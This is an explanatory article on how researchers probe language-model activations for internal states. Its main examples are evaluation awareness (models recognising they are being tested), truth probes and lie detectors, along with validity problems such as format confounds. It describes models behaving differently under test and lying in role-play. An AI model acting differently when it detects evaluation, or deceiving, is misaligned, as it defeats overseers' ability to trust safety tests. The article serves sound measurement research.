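# How to measure whether a language model has acquired a new internal state

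## What it means to say a model has a new internal state

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set by training it on enormous amounts of writing. Researchers claim that some models have acquired internal states: beliefs about the world, conditions that resemble emotions, awareness of tests, and some access to their own processing. For measurement, an internal state is a condition of the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that carries specific information and may affect what the model does next. A state is emergent if it was absent earlier in training, before a particular training stage, or in smaller models. These definitions do not settle whether a state is conscious or felt.

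A much-studied example is the claim that a model "knows it is being tested", which researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers judge the safety of their models largely by testing them, and the results mean little if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model remarked so often that it was being evaluated. The practical problem is much clearer than what "knows" means in such a case.

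### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how they work. The program cuts a prompt into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through many layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that in "New Orleans is in" the numbers at "Orleans" reflect the "New" before it. A small conventional neural network then processes the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. To write a passage, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs again.

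A layer does not overwrite the numbers it receives. It adds its own result to them, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $a_\ell^i$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$a_\ell^i = a_{\ell-1}^i + u_\ell^i,$$

where $u_\ell^i$ is whatever layer $\ell$ computed from tokens 1 to $i$. In a large model this list has thousands of entries. The next-token prediction depends only on the list at the last token after the last layer, so any information that affects the next word must have reached that list by then.

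A list of thousands of numbers can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Later layers read the residual stream largely through weighted sums of its entries, and a weighted sum measures how far the point lies along some direction. Information arranged along a direction is therefore easy for later layers to read. This makes a direction a sensible first guess at how a model stores a concept, though it remains a guess for any particular concept.

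Heidari and colleagues looked for a direction of this kind with 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one framed it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). At each layer they took the activation at the last token, written $a_\ell(x)$ for a prompt $x$, and subtracted the average for the test versions from the average for the ordinary ones:

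$$v_\ell = \bar a_\ell^{\,\text{use}} - \bar a_\ell^{\,\text{test}},$$

where each bar marks an average over the 16 prompts of that kind. The researchers scaled the result to length one, giving $\hat v_\ell$, and scored any new prompt $x$ by its projection, $s_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x)^\top \hat v_\ell$. High scores mean "ordinary use" and low scores mean "test". Suppose activations had only two entries, with real-user prompts averaging (4, 3) and evaluator prompts (1, 3). The difference is (3, 0) and the direction (1, 0). A new prompt at (2, 7) scores 2, which is closer to 1 than to 4, so it falls on the test side; its second entry plays no part. A direction used in this way is a simple form of probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts a label from a model's activations.

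### Passing states, lasting dispositions and three senses of "new"

During a conversation, a model's activations change with every token while its weights stay fixed. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard transformer keeps no memory between sessions, so whatever it picked up from a prompt disappears with the activations. "The model knows it is being tested" can therefore describe either a passing state, present while the model reads this prompt, or a lasting disposition in the weights to enter that state whenever a prompt resembles a test. Claims that a model has *acquired* a state are about the disposition. Experimenters can record only passing states, so they have to infer the disposition from many of them. Comparing different prompts in one model shows when the state occurs, but showing that the disposition is new requires running the same prompts on two versions of the model.

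A state is new relative to another version of the model, and the sense of "new" determines which version. A state is new in training if an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) lacked it. It is new after a training stage if the model had it after that stage but not before. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer questions may have a state that its base model, trained only to predict text, lacked. It is new at a larger scale if smaller models of the same design lack it.

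Heidari and colleagues studied evaluation awareness in four published versions of the Olmo 3 models: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, one trained further on human preferences between answers, and one trained to reason at length. The base model's activations already separated tests from ordinary use, so later training did not create this information. Fine-tuning sharpened the separation and rotated the direction in the activations that marks it. The new direction's cosine similarity with the base direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one, while the directions in all the later versions agreed at 0.998 or better. The models' answers changed more. In the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness of a test rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after fine-tuning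 and 6.1% in the reasoning version.

Evaluation awareness increases more smoothly with model size than the word "emergence" suggests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) found that the awareness probes could detect grew as a power law from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had 37 open models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Models of up to 2 billion parameters scored near 0.5, and each tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Within a model family, fine-tuning to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17. A comparison across sizes therefore has to hold the training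 recipe fixed, or it may mistake the effect of a training stage for an effect of size.

### Four claims of increasing strength

"The model knows it is being tested" can express any of four claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A probe can tell tests from ordinary use by the activations | Success on unfamiliar prompts, beyond what length, format or topic explain | The probe follows format or topic once these vary independently of testing |
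| The model uses it | The difference affects what the model does | Adding or removing the direction changes behaviour as predicted; random directions do not | Behaviour specific to tests persists after the information is gone |
| The model's reports depend on it | Statements such as "this looks like a test" vary with the state | Changing the state while the text stays fixed changes the statement | The statement stays the same when the state changes |
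| The model represents it as its own state | The model also has a state *about* its treating the prompt as a test | That further state generalises, and guides other processing such as hedging | Reports follow some side effect of the state when the two come apart |

Most studies begin with decodability. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues compared their probes with random probes and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. Heidari and colleagues tested their probes on 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. For each of six models, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7. At several other layers the score fell below 0.5, which means the probe ranked the two groups backwards.

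Tests also tend to have a distinctive format, with lettered options and fixed templates. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a standard probe on benchmark questions against chat requests, then had another model rewrite real chat requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and missed all the conversational prompts that stood in for informal tests. When the training data varied format and purpose separately, the false alarms fell to 7.2% and the probe caught all the conversational prompts. However, those prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so a probe that had only learned the dataset's style would do just as well. The standard probe's false alarms are firmer evidence. They show that it doesn't isolate testing from format, but they don't rule out that the model's internal state contains information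 about whether it is being tested.

A network can also contain information that has no effect on its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel with human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. To show that a model uses the information, an experimenter has to intervene, for instance by steering (adding a vector to the activations while the model runs). Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards the test side, and another model rated how far their answers showed awareness of a test, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ratings rose by up to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5 points for three of the models. The fourth responded erratically and often produced nothing.

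Hu and colleagues add that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. For example, Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three layers and shifted the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random vectors had no such effect. However, steering towards "test" made the model *less* safe. The direction therefore matters, but the obvious explanation, that the model behaves well when it treats a prompt as a test, looks wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly notes that a successful intervention may not reveal how the unmodified model computes. It is also hard to show that a model doesn't use a component, because other parts of the network can partly compensate when an experimenter removes it.

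The steering results show that a model's remarks about tests *can* depend on the direction. It is less clear whether they do in normal operation. Across individual prompts, Heidari and colleagues found correlations below 0.19 between the probe's score and the rated awareness in the answers, and in most models these were no better than with a random direction. However, all 1,000 prompts came from the same benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers were rated zero, so neither the scores nor the ratings had much room to vary. This weakens the low correlations as evidence against dependence.

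A report can also be correct for the wrong reason. For example, a model may mention a test because the prompt contains lettered options, much as any reader would. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore requires that a report draw on something in the model's internal states that the input alone does not provide. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets criteria for introspective reports, including accuracy and a causal path that stays inside the network. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies these criteria.

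Even a report that passes such checks may fall short of the strongest claim. It may be about the prompt ("This prompt is a test") rather than about the model ("I am treating this prompt as a test"). Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size. The rule would reliably detect interventions without monitoring anything. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) raises the same worry about detectors that trigger stock phrases a model has learned from human writing. As better evidence, Singh and colleagues suggest a feature that responds to every relevant kind of case, that other processes use as information about the model's own processing, and that researchers can separate from the cue that triggers it. They concede that they have no direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one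 state a representation of another.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. They judge these measurements by their construct validity, the degree to which a measurement reflects the thing, or construct, it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces this standard to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. For internal states, it helps to divide the standard into four parts.

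Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same state. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to evaluation awareness, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. For example, models' skill at recognising test transcripts correlated at −0.11 with how well a probe could distinguish those transcripts from others using the models' activations. A modest true correlation could go undetected with 32 to 36 models, but measures of a single trait should agree far more than this.

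A measure has discriminant validity if it distinguishes a state from similar states. Devbunova's rewritten requests test this. Nayan and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on the models' own judgements, using the same prompts. The best score was 0.622, and one Gemma model fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something that was not used to build it, such as how a model will act on new prompts. The one significant correlation in the study by Nayan and colleagues comes closest to this. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their answers to harmful requests less when the framing changed (a correlation of −0.79), and model size did not explain the link. But the correlation is across models, so it does not predict what any one model will do on a given prompt.

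Causal validity requires interventions on the state to have the effects the claim implies. The *Case Study* of probing on the Mechanistic Validity website divides this requirement into necessity, which means that removing the direction stops the behaviour, and sufficiency, which means that adding it produces the behaviour. It notes that ordinary probing tests neither.

### Four ways a measurement can fail

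In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that tracked the emotions in the pictures. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar trouble, since common methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The paper treats an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. If $t(q)$ is the network's true answer to a question $q$, $e(q)$ the answer according to explanation $e$, and $D$ the size of the error, then the explanation's expected error is

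$$L(e) = \sum_{q} \mu(q)\, D\big(t(q),\, e(q)\big),$$

where $\mu$ fixes which questions count and how often each comes up. Four kinds of failure follow.

Estimation error comes from limited data and from picking the best of many probes. With 100 prompts of each kind, the AUROC of a probe with no predictive power varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best probe from several dozen layers can look predictive by luck.

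Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a model encodes "test" differently for mathematics and for questions about honesty, no single direction will capture the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the dispute over whether concepts are directions as a question of misspecification, which researchers could answer by measuring the error of the best linear explanation.

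Several incompatible explanations may also fit equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. For example, "test", "lettered options" and "question with a known answer" all sort a typical training set in the same way. For probes, the paper recommends narrowing the class of permitted explanations. With interventions, the difficulty is that several pathways may each be enough to produce a behaviour, and the remedy is to use more targeted interventions.

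The last failure is to measure something other than what one claims, as when a researcher decodes a concept and claims that the network computes it. In the formula, $\mu$ covers the wrong questions. More data reduces estimation error but does not fix this mismatch, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on a million prompts is still only evidence that the concept can be decoded.

### Criteria for belief, and the trouble with "knows"

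Knowing something requires believing it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: what one decodes should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Some early probes for truth scored above 80% on simple facts, but once the test sentences included negations they fell to between 40% and 60%.
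- *Coherence*: a sentence and its negation should receive opposite values, and paraphrases the same one. This is too weak by itself, because "most Westerners believe it" is about as coherent as "it is true".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding should work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against this, since the direction for truth seems to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.
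- *Use*: the model should rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

They also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to be wrong. They consider it redundant for truth, but it matters for evaluation awareness. Devbunova counted the 94.5% of rewritten requests as probe errors, but the model itself may have mistaken those requests for tests, in which case the probe correctly detected a mistaken belief. Probe scores cannot distinguish between these explanations. One would have to check whether the model also behaves on such requests as it does on real tests.

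Some critics think that words like "knows" and "believes" assume too much. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the trained system succeeds. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. This reply counters the claim that a text predictor *could not* have beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model has them.

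A narrower form of the objection still holds. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define their terms functionally, but argue that readers are likely to take a phrase like "introspective awareness" to mean more than the experiments support. "Knows it is being tested" has the same problem, since readers will naturally take it to include all four claims when the study may have tested only one. Herrmann and Levinstein apply a similar restriction to their own vocabulary. They think it would probably not be very useful to describe a model as having beliefs if none of its representations meet their criteria.

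## Training a probe to read a state

A probe tests the weakest of the four claims, that a model's activations contain information about a state. An experimenter records activations on examples with and without the state, fits a rule that separates the two groups, and checks the rule on new examples. Each step involves choices that can change the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) compares 12 versions of one published probing method, all consistent with its description. The versions differed in details such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the scores, more than any other single factor and far more than the choice of model.

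### From examples to a score

Ideally, the two groups of examples differ only in the property of interest, because the fitting procedure will use any difference that predicts the label. The 16 prompt pairs that Heidari and colleagues used come close, since both prompts in a pair set the same task. Many researchers instead take two existing datasets, such as benchmark questions and chat logs, which is much easier, but two datasets usually differ in many other ways.

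The experimenter then chooses which activations to use. A 32-layer model reading a 100-token prompt produces 3,200 lists of numbers, and a typical probe uses one of them or an average over tokens. The last token is a popular choice because attention can bring it information from the whole prompt, but a probe there can still miss things. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, Heidari and colleagues found that a last-token probe worked in the earliest layers but fell to about chance in later layers, whereas averaging over tokens still separated tests from ordinary use in the middle layers. Token positions may also not match between models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) notes that the third token from the end can be a different kind of token in each model family, because families format chats differently.

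Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a probe at each one and keeping the best. They need separate data for this choice, or the best score will be partly luck. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared several older lie detectors, using the earliest layer with the highest score on validation data. This rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 for two of the detectors, so the researchers instead chose their layers by performance on a role-play dataset and got layers 22 and 36. The best layer is also a poor guide to where a state is located. When Noël resampled the test prompts from a study of evaluation awareness, the best layer moved across a median of 26% of the network's depth, and as much as 83%, because many layers scored almost equally well.

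Next comes the rule itself. The simplest is the difference of means, which Heidari and colleagues used. The main alternative is logistic regression, which turns an activation $a$ into a probability that the state is present,

$$p(y=1 \mid a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top a + b)}},$$

and chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

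The sum penalises confident mistakes on the training labels $y_i$. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, the regression could separate almost any training set perfectly, because an activation has thousands of entries and there may be only a few hundred examples.

The difference of means and logistic regression can weight the same entries differently. Suppose that two entries are each one unit higher, on average, when the state is present, but the second fluctuates ten times as much as the first. The difference of means weights them equally, while logistic regression relies mostly on the steadier first entry. Logistic regression therefore tends to do better on data like its training data, but it can also pick up cues peculiar to that data, and it needs more examples. Devbunova trained logistic regressions on 1,076 prompts of each kind, while Heidari and colleagues computed their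 difference of means from 16 pairs.

Testing the probe on a random fifth of the prompts, held back from training, only shows that it has not memorised individual examples, because whatever else distinguishes the two training sets also distinguishes the held-back prompts. A dataset from another source is a harder test. The most informative examples separate the state from the features that usually accompany it, such as an ordinary request in the format of an exam question.

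### How powerful a probe should be

Both of these rules are linear, meaning they add up the entries of the activation with fixed weights. A small neural network can learn more complicated patterns, but its success is harder to interpret. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that activations may preserve everything about the input, in which case a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn *any* labelling of it. High accuracy might then reflect the probe's own learning.

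To measure this, they proposed control tasks. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always have tag 17. A probe can only learn such tags by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

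A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags but made the probe much more able to memorise. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

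A weakness of selectivity is that it depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This gave it the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested it was not the worst probe. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot encode random tags, because a random tag depends only on the word, and activations contain information about which word the model is reading. Hewitt and Liang saw a related effect in two layers of ELMo. Probes on the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

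There is also a case for more powerful probes. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training data gave the robot's starting and final states, and the researchers trained probes to read its position and heading partway through. Linear probes did worst in all four comparisons. To separate the model's contribution from the probe's, the researchers also trained probes on the states that would have resulted if the commands had meant something else, for example if "turn right" had turned the robot left, and subtracted these probes' accuracy from that of the originals. This reversed one result. With the largest probe, raw accuracy was about 58% for steps at which the robot's state was never shown in training and about 51% for steps at which it was. After subtraction, the figures were about 7 and 15 points, respectively.

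Whether to use a linear probe or one with a hidden layer depends on the question. A linear probe shows roughly what later layers can easily use, because they read activations largely through weighted sums. Jayabahu gave a model the lengths of two queues and a rule such as "the overflow bit is 1 if P is holding fewer than Q", and trained a linear probe to read the bit. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached a perfect score at a later layer. No weighted sum of the queue lengths and the rule gives the bit, because reversing the rule reverses the effect of the lengths. A probe with a hidden layer might have computed the bit from the lengths and the rule at an early layer, which would have looked like an inference by the model.

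Researchers still use control tasks, with different labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as the baseline for judging probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses AUROC instead of accuracy to judge probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Success was more common early in the chain, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control's AUROC by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

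A difference of means has little capacity to memorise, so it needs another control. Noël keeps the prompt pairs and randomly swaps which member counts as the test:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two activations in pair $i$. The swaps remove the meaning of the direction and leave everything else about the method in place. Noël applied this to published probes for evaluation awareness in four Qwen models, whose reported score was the distance of AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. The scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For the largest model the published score was 0.190, while the scrambled directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompts were formatted. For a score taken from the best of many layers, 0.5 is therefore the wrong baseline.

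Description length is another way to account for the effort behind a probe's accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has both activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and $n_1$ examples in the first block, the total is

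$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\,\sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i)},$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th of $S$ blocks, and $q_{j-1}(y_i)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks gives to the correct label of example $i$.

Suppose there are 16 prompts with two possible labels. Encoding each of the first four labels takes one bit. If the probe trained on those four gives each later label a probability of 0.9, each later label takes $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits, and the total is about 5.8 bits. If the probe learns a different pattern more slowly, so that it still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after four examples and reaches 0.9 only after eight, the total is about 9.2 bits. Both probes end up equally good, so their final accuracy does not show the difference in how quickly they learned.

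Voita and Titov found that accuracy was misleading in the lowest layer of ELMo. A probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones, which suggested that the activations encoded the random tags better. The description lengths indicated the opposite, because the real tags took only 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302. In the next layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags took 515.

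Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), but studies of evaluation awareness and truth usually report AUROC. Neither random labels nor description length would solve the main problem in those studies, which is that a probe may learn only the format of the benchmark. The format is a simple, regular pattern, so such a probe could still be highly selective and have a short description length.

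### Probes for evaluation awareness

Nguyen and colleagues built their evaluation-awareness probes from contrasting prompts. According to Nayan and colleagues, the method takes the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt at each layer, projects every token of a new prompt onto that direction, and averages the results. Nguyen and colleagues reported that their probes worked on datasets they had not trained on. They and several later groups used 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, in which the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests.

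Noël trained a classifier on only the words in those 400 prompts, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, so the length baseline that Nguyen and colleagues used could not have revealed how well wording predicts the labels. The word classifier had an advantage over the probes because it was trained on labels from the test set. Even so, a high score on these prompts is weak evidence of anything beyond sensitivity to wording.

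Devbunova used a two-by-two design to separate format from context. The table shows how often two probes at layer 24 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model classified each kind of prompt as "evaluation". Devbunova trained the standard probe on only the kinds of prompt in the first and third rows, as earlier studies had done, and the paired probe on all four.

| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
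|---|---|---|---|
| Test in benchmark format | Three benchmarks of school and exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test in casual format | First lines of dialogues from the MuTual dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use in casual format | User requests from ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use in benchmark format | ShareGPT requests that another model rewrote | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Several checks suggest that the standard probe responds to layout. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training groups, whose medians had been 248 and 113 characters. When ordinary requests were rewritten in an academic tone with the same structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. The rewriting model had also added answers to some of the new multiple-choice questions. Before Devbunova removed them, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of these prompts as tests, so the leaked answers had made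 the effect look smaller. The pattern was nearly identical at every layer reported.

The paired probe may have scored well by recognising the source datasets. It was evaluated on a random fifth of the same pool that supplied its training prompts. Every "ordinary use" prompt in that pool began as a ShareGPT request, and every "test" prompt came from one of four other datasets. The probe could therefore have used ShareGPT's subject matter to tell the labels apart, or the style of the model that did the rewriting, because that model rewrote only the ordinary requests. The perfect score on MuTual is another reason to suspect this, because the opening line of a dialogue contains little to show that anyone is testing the model. Checking would require leaving a whole source out of training and having the same model rewrite the benchmark questions too.

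The probes also gave conflicting results on safety benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probes consistently classified these benchmarks as tests, whereas both of Devbunova's probes classified all 920 prompts from two such benchmarks as ordinary use. The two studies seem to have measured different things under the same name.

Later studies matched their prompts more closely. Heidari and colleagues paired prompts that share a task, so differences in topic between two datasets cannot shape the probe's direction. Such differences can still affect the test, which compared real user prompts with an honesty benchmark. A control with random directions showed that the separation was not a general property of the activations, but it could not show which difference between the two datasets the probe had detected.

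Noël took the matching furthest, placing identical task text inside 36 pairs of framings, which combined six announcements of an evaluation with six descriptions of ordinary use. If each pair isolated the same concept, the 36 directions should nearly coincide. Two directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but with different framings the similarity was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The choice of framing also determined whether scores rose or fell with model size. Noël estimates that comparing models would require about nine framings, while most studies use one. These results call the measurement into question but don't settle whether models represent being tested. Across all framings, the directions share 27.3% of their variance.

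Nayan and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained a logistic regression on activations from the original prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where rewriting cut one model's own accuracy at identifying tests from 57.5% to 33.8%. The activations clearly still contained the information the probe used. But the original test prompts also differ from the other prompts in vocabulary and subject, and a paraphrase keeps the subject, so the result does not show that this information is about testing.

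All of these studies label prompts by where they came from, although a model may mistake a benchmark question for a real request. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, instead labeled each prompt by how the model treated it. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add a section sign to its answer when it treated a prompt as a test, then tried to predict the sign with ten probes fitted to the original model. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks, ranging from 0.850 on a set of reasoning problems to 0.512 on a benchmark designed for evaluation awareness. The four directions from contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. The one with a median of 0.485 came from the same earlier study as the 16 pairs used by Heidari and colleagues, whose probes exceeded 0.7 when the labels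 came from datasets.

The probes may not be the only reason for these low scores. The sign appears mostly on prompts that look like exam questions. It appeared on over 99% of prompts from two question-answering benchmarks, but on only 5% from a benchmark of harmful requests. The extra training may also have changed how the model encodes the distinction, which would lower the scores of probes fitted to the original model. Still, a probe that sorts datasets well may do little better than chance at identifying which prompts a model treats as tests.

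### Probes for truth and lies

Truth probes use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, while lie detectors use them to predict whether the model is saying something it believes to be false. Role-play makes it unclear what counts as a lie. When a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, the statement fits the character but contradicts the model's default belief. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie, because users would see the same falsehood whether or not the model was playing a character. They define the default belief as the answer the model gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie.

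They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing 15 characters, including an astrologer and a medieval physician. Each question had a correct answer from the ordinary assistant and a wrong one from the character. In the first comparison, each answer followed the system prompt (the opening instructions to the model) that had produced it. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the character's prompt, without detecting whether the answer was true, so the second comparison placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets. The table shows AUROCs for most of the probes, all on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

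| What the probe trained on | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
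| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Chat statements plus instructed wrong answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The third probe in the table was trained only on true statements, with varying instructions before them, so it had no examples from which to learn truth itself. With a shared prompt, it scored below chance. The compliance scores are even worse, and a score of 0.032 means the probe almost always ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. In ordinary training data, honest answers are also obedient, so a probe can't learn from that data which of the two to detect.

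The new probe's training data also included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience conflicted. Its perfect compliance score is therefore unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The role-play scores are better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play characters. The probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models in both comparisons. There are probably other confounding properties that nobody has identified yet. On a Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the compliance test and two similar tests almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 when both answers shared a prompt.

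The first two rows show a simple failure of transfer. Both probes trained on the same facts about cities and translations, but the one that saw them only as bare sentences did much worse on chat. Transfer between subjects and kinds of deception is just as uneven. Jayabahu cites a study in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions reached between 0.96 and 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception, and another that reported 0.374 for deception on instruction. The second study fitted about 2,000 probes and traced 70.6% of the variation in their AUROC to the system prompts used for training. Broader training data can help. The early truth probes that failed on negated sentences had learned a mixture of truth and sentence polarity, and later researchers separated the two by adding negated examples.

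### What a failed probe shows

A truth probe can fail even when the model still represents the truth. Jayabahu shows why, using a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same. A probe trained only on allies therefore receives identical labels whether the experimenter calls it a truth probe or a probe for the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing, and more data about allies cannot resolve it.

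With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the true bit, so a probe that ranks the true bit with an AUROC of $A$ ranks the required answer with an AUROC of $1 - A$. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that always answered rivals falsely, a probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals for the true bit at the final layer, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. The same activations still encoded the true bit, because a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for it. The first probe had ranked the true bit in reverse order.

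The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. It also needed labelled examples of false answers, which a researcher may not have. The main limitation is that the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the input. The queue experiment partly checked for this, because the model had to work the bit out. In the later layers, a probe trained on two of that experiment's question templates scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two. But the model gave false answers on only some of its trials with rivals, so the experiment did not reproduce the most striking case.

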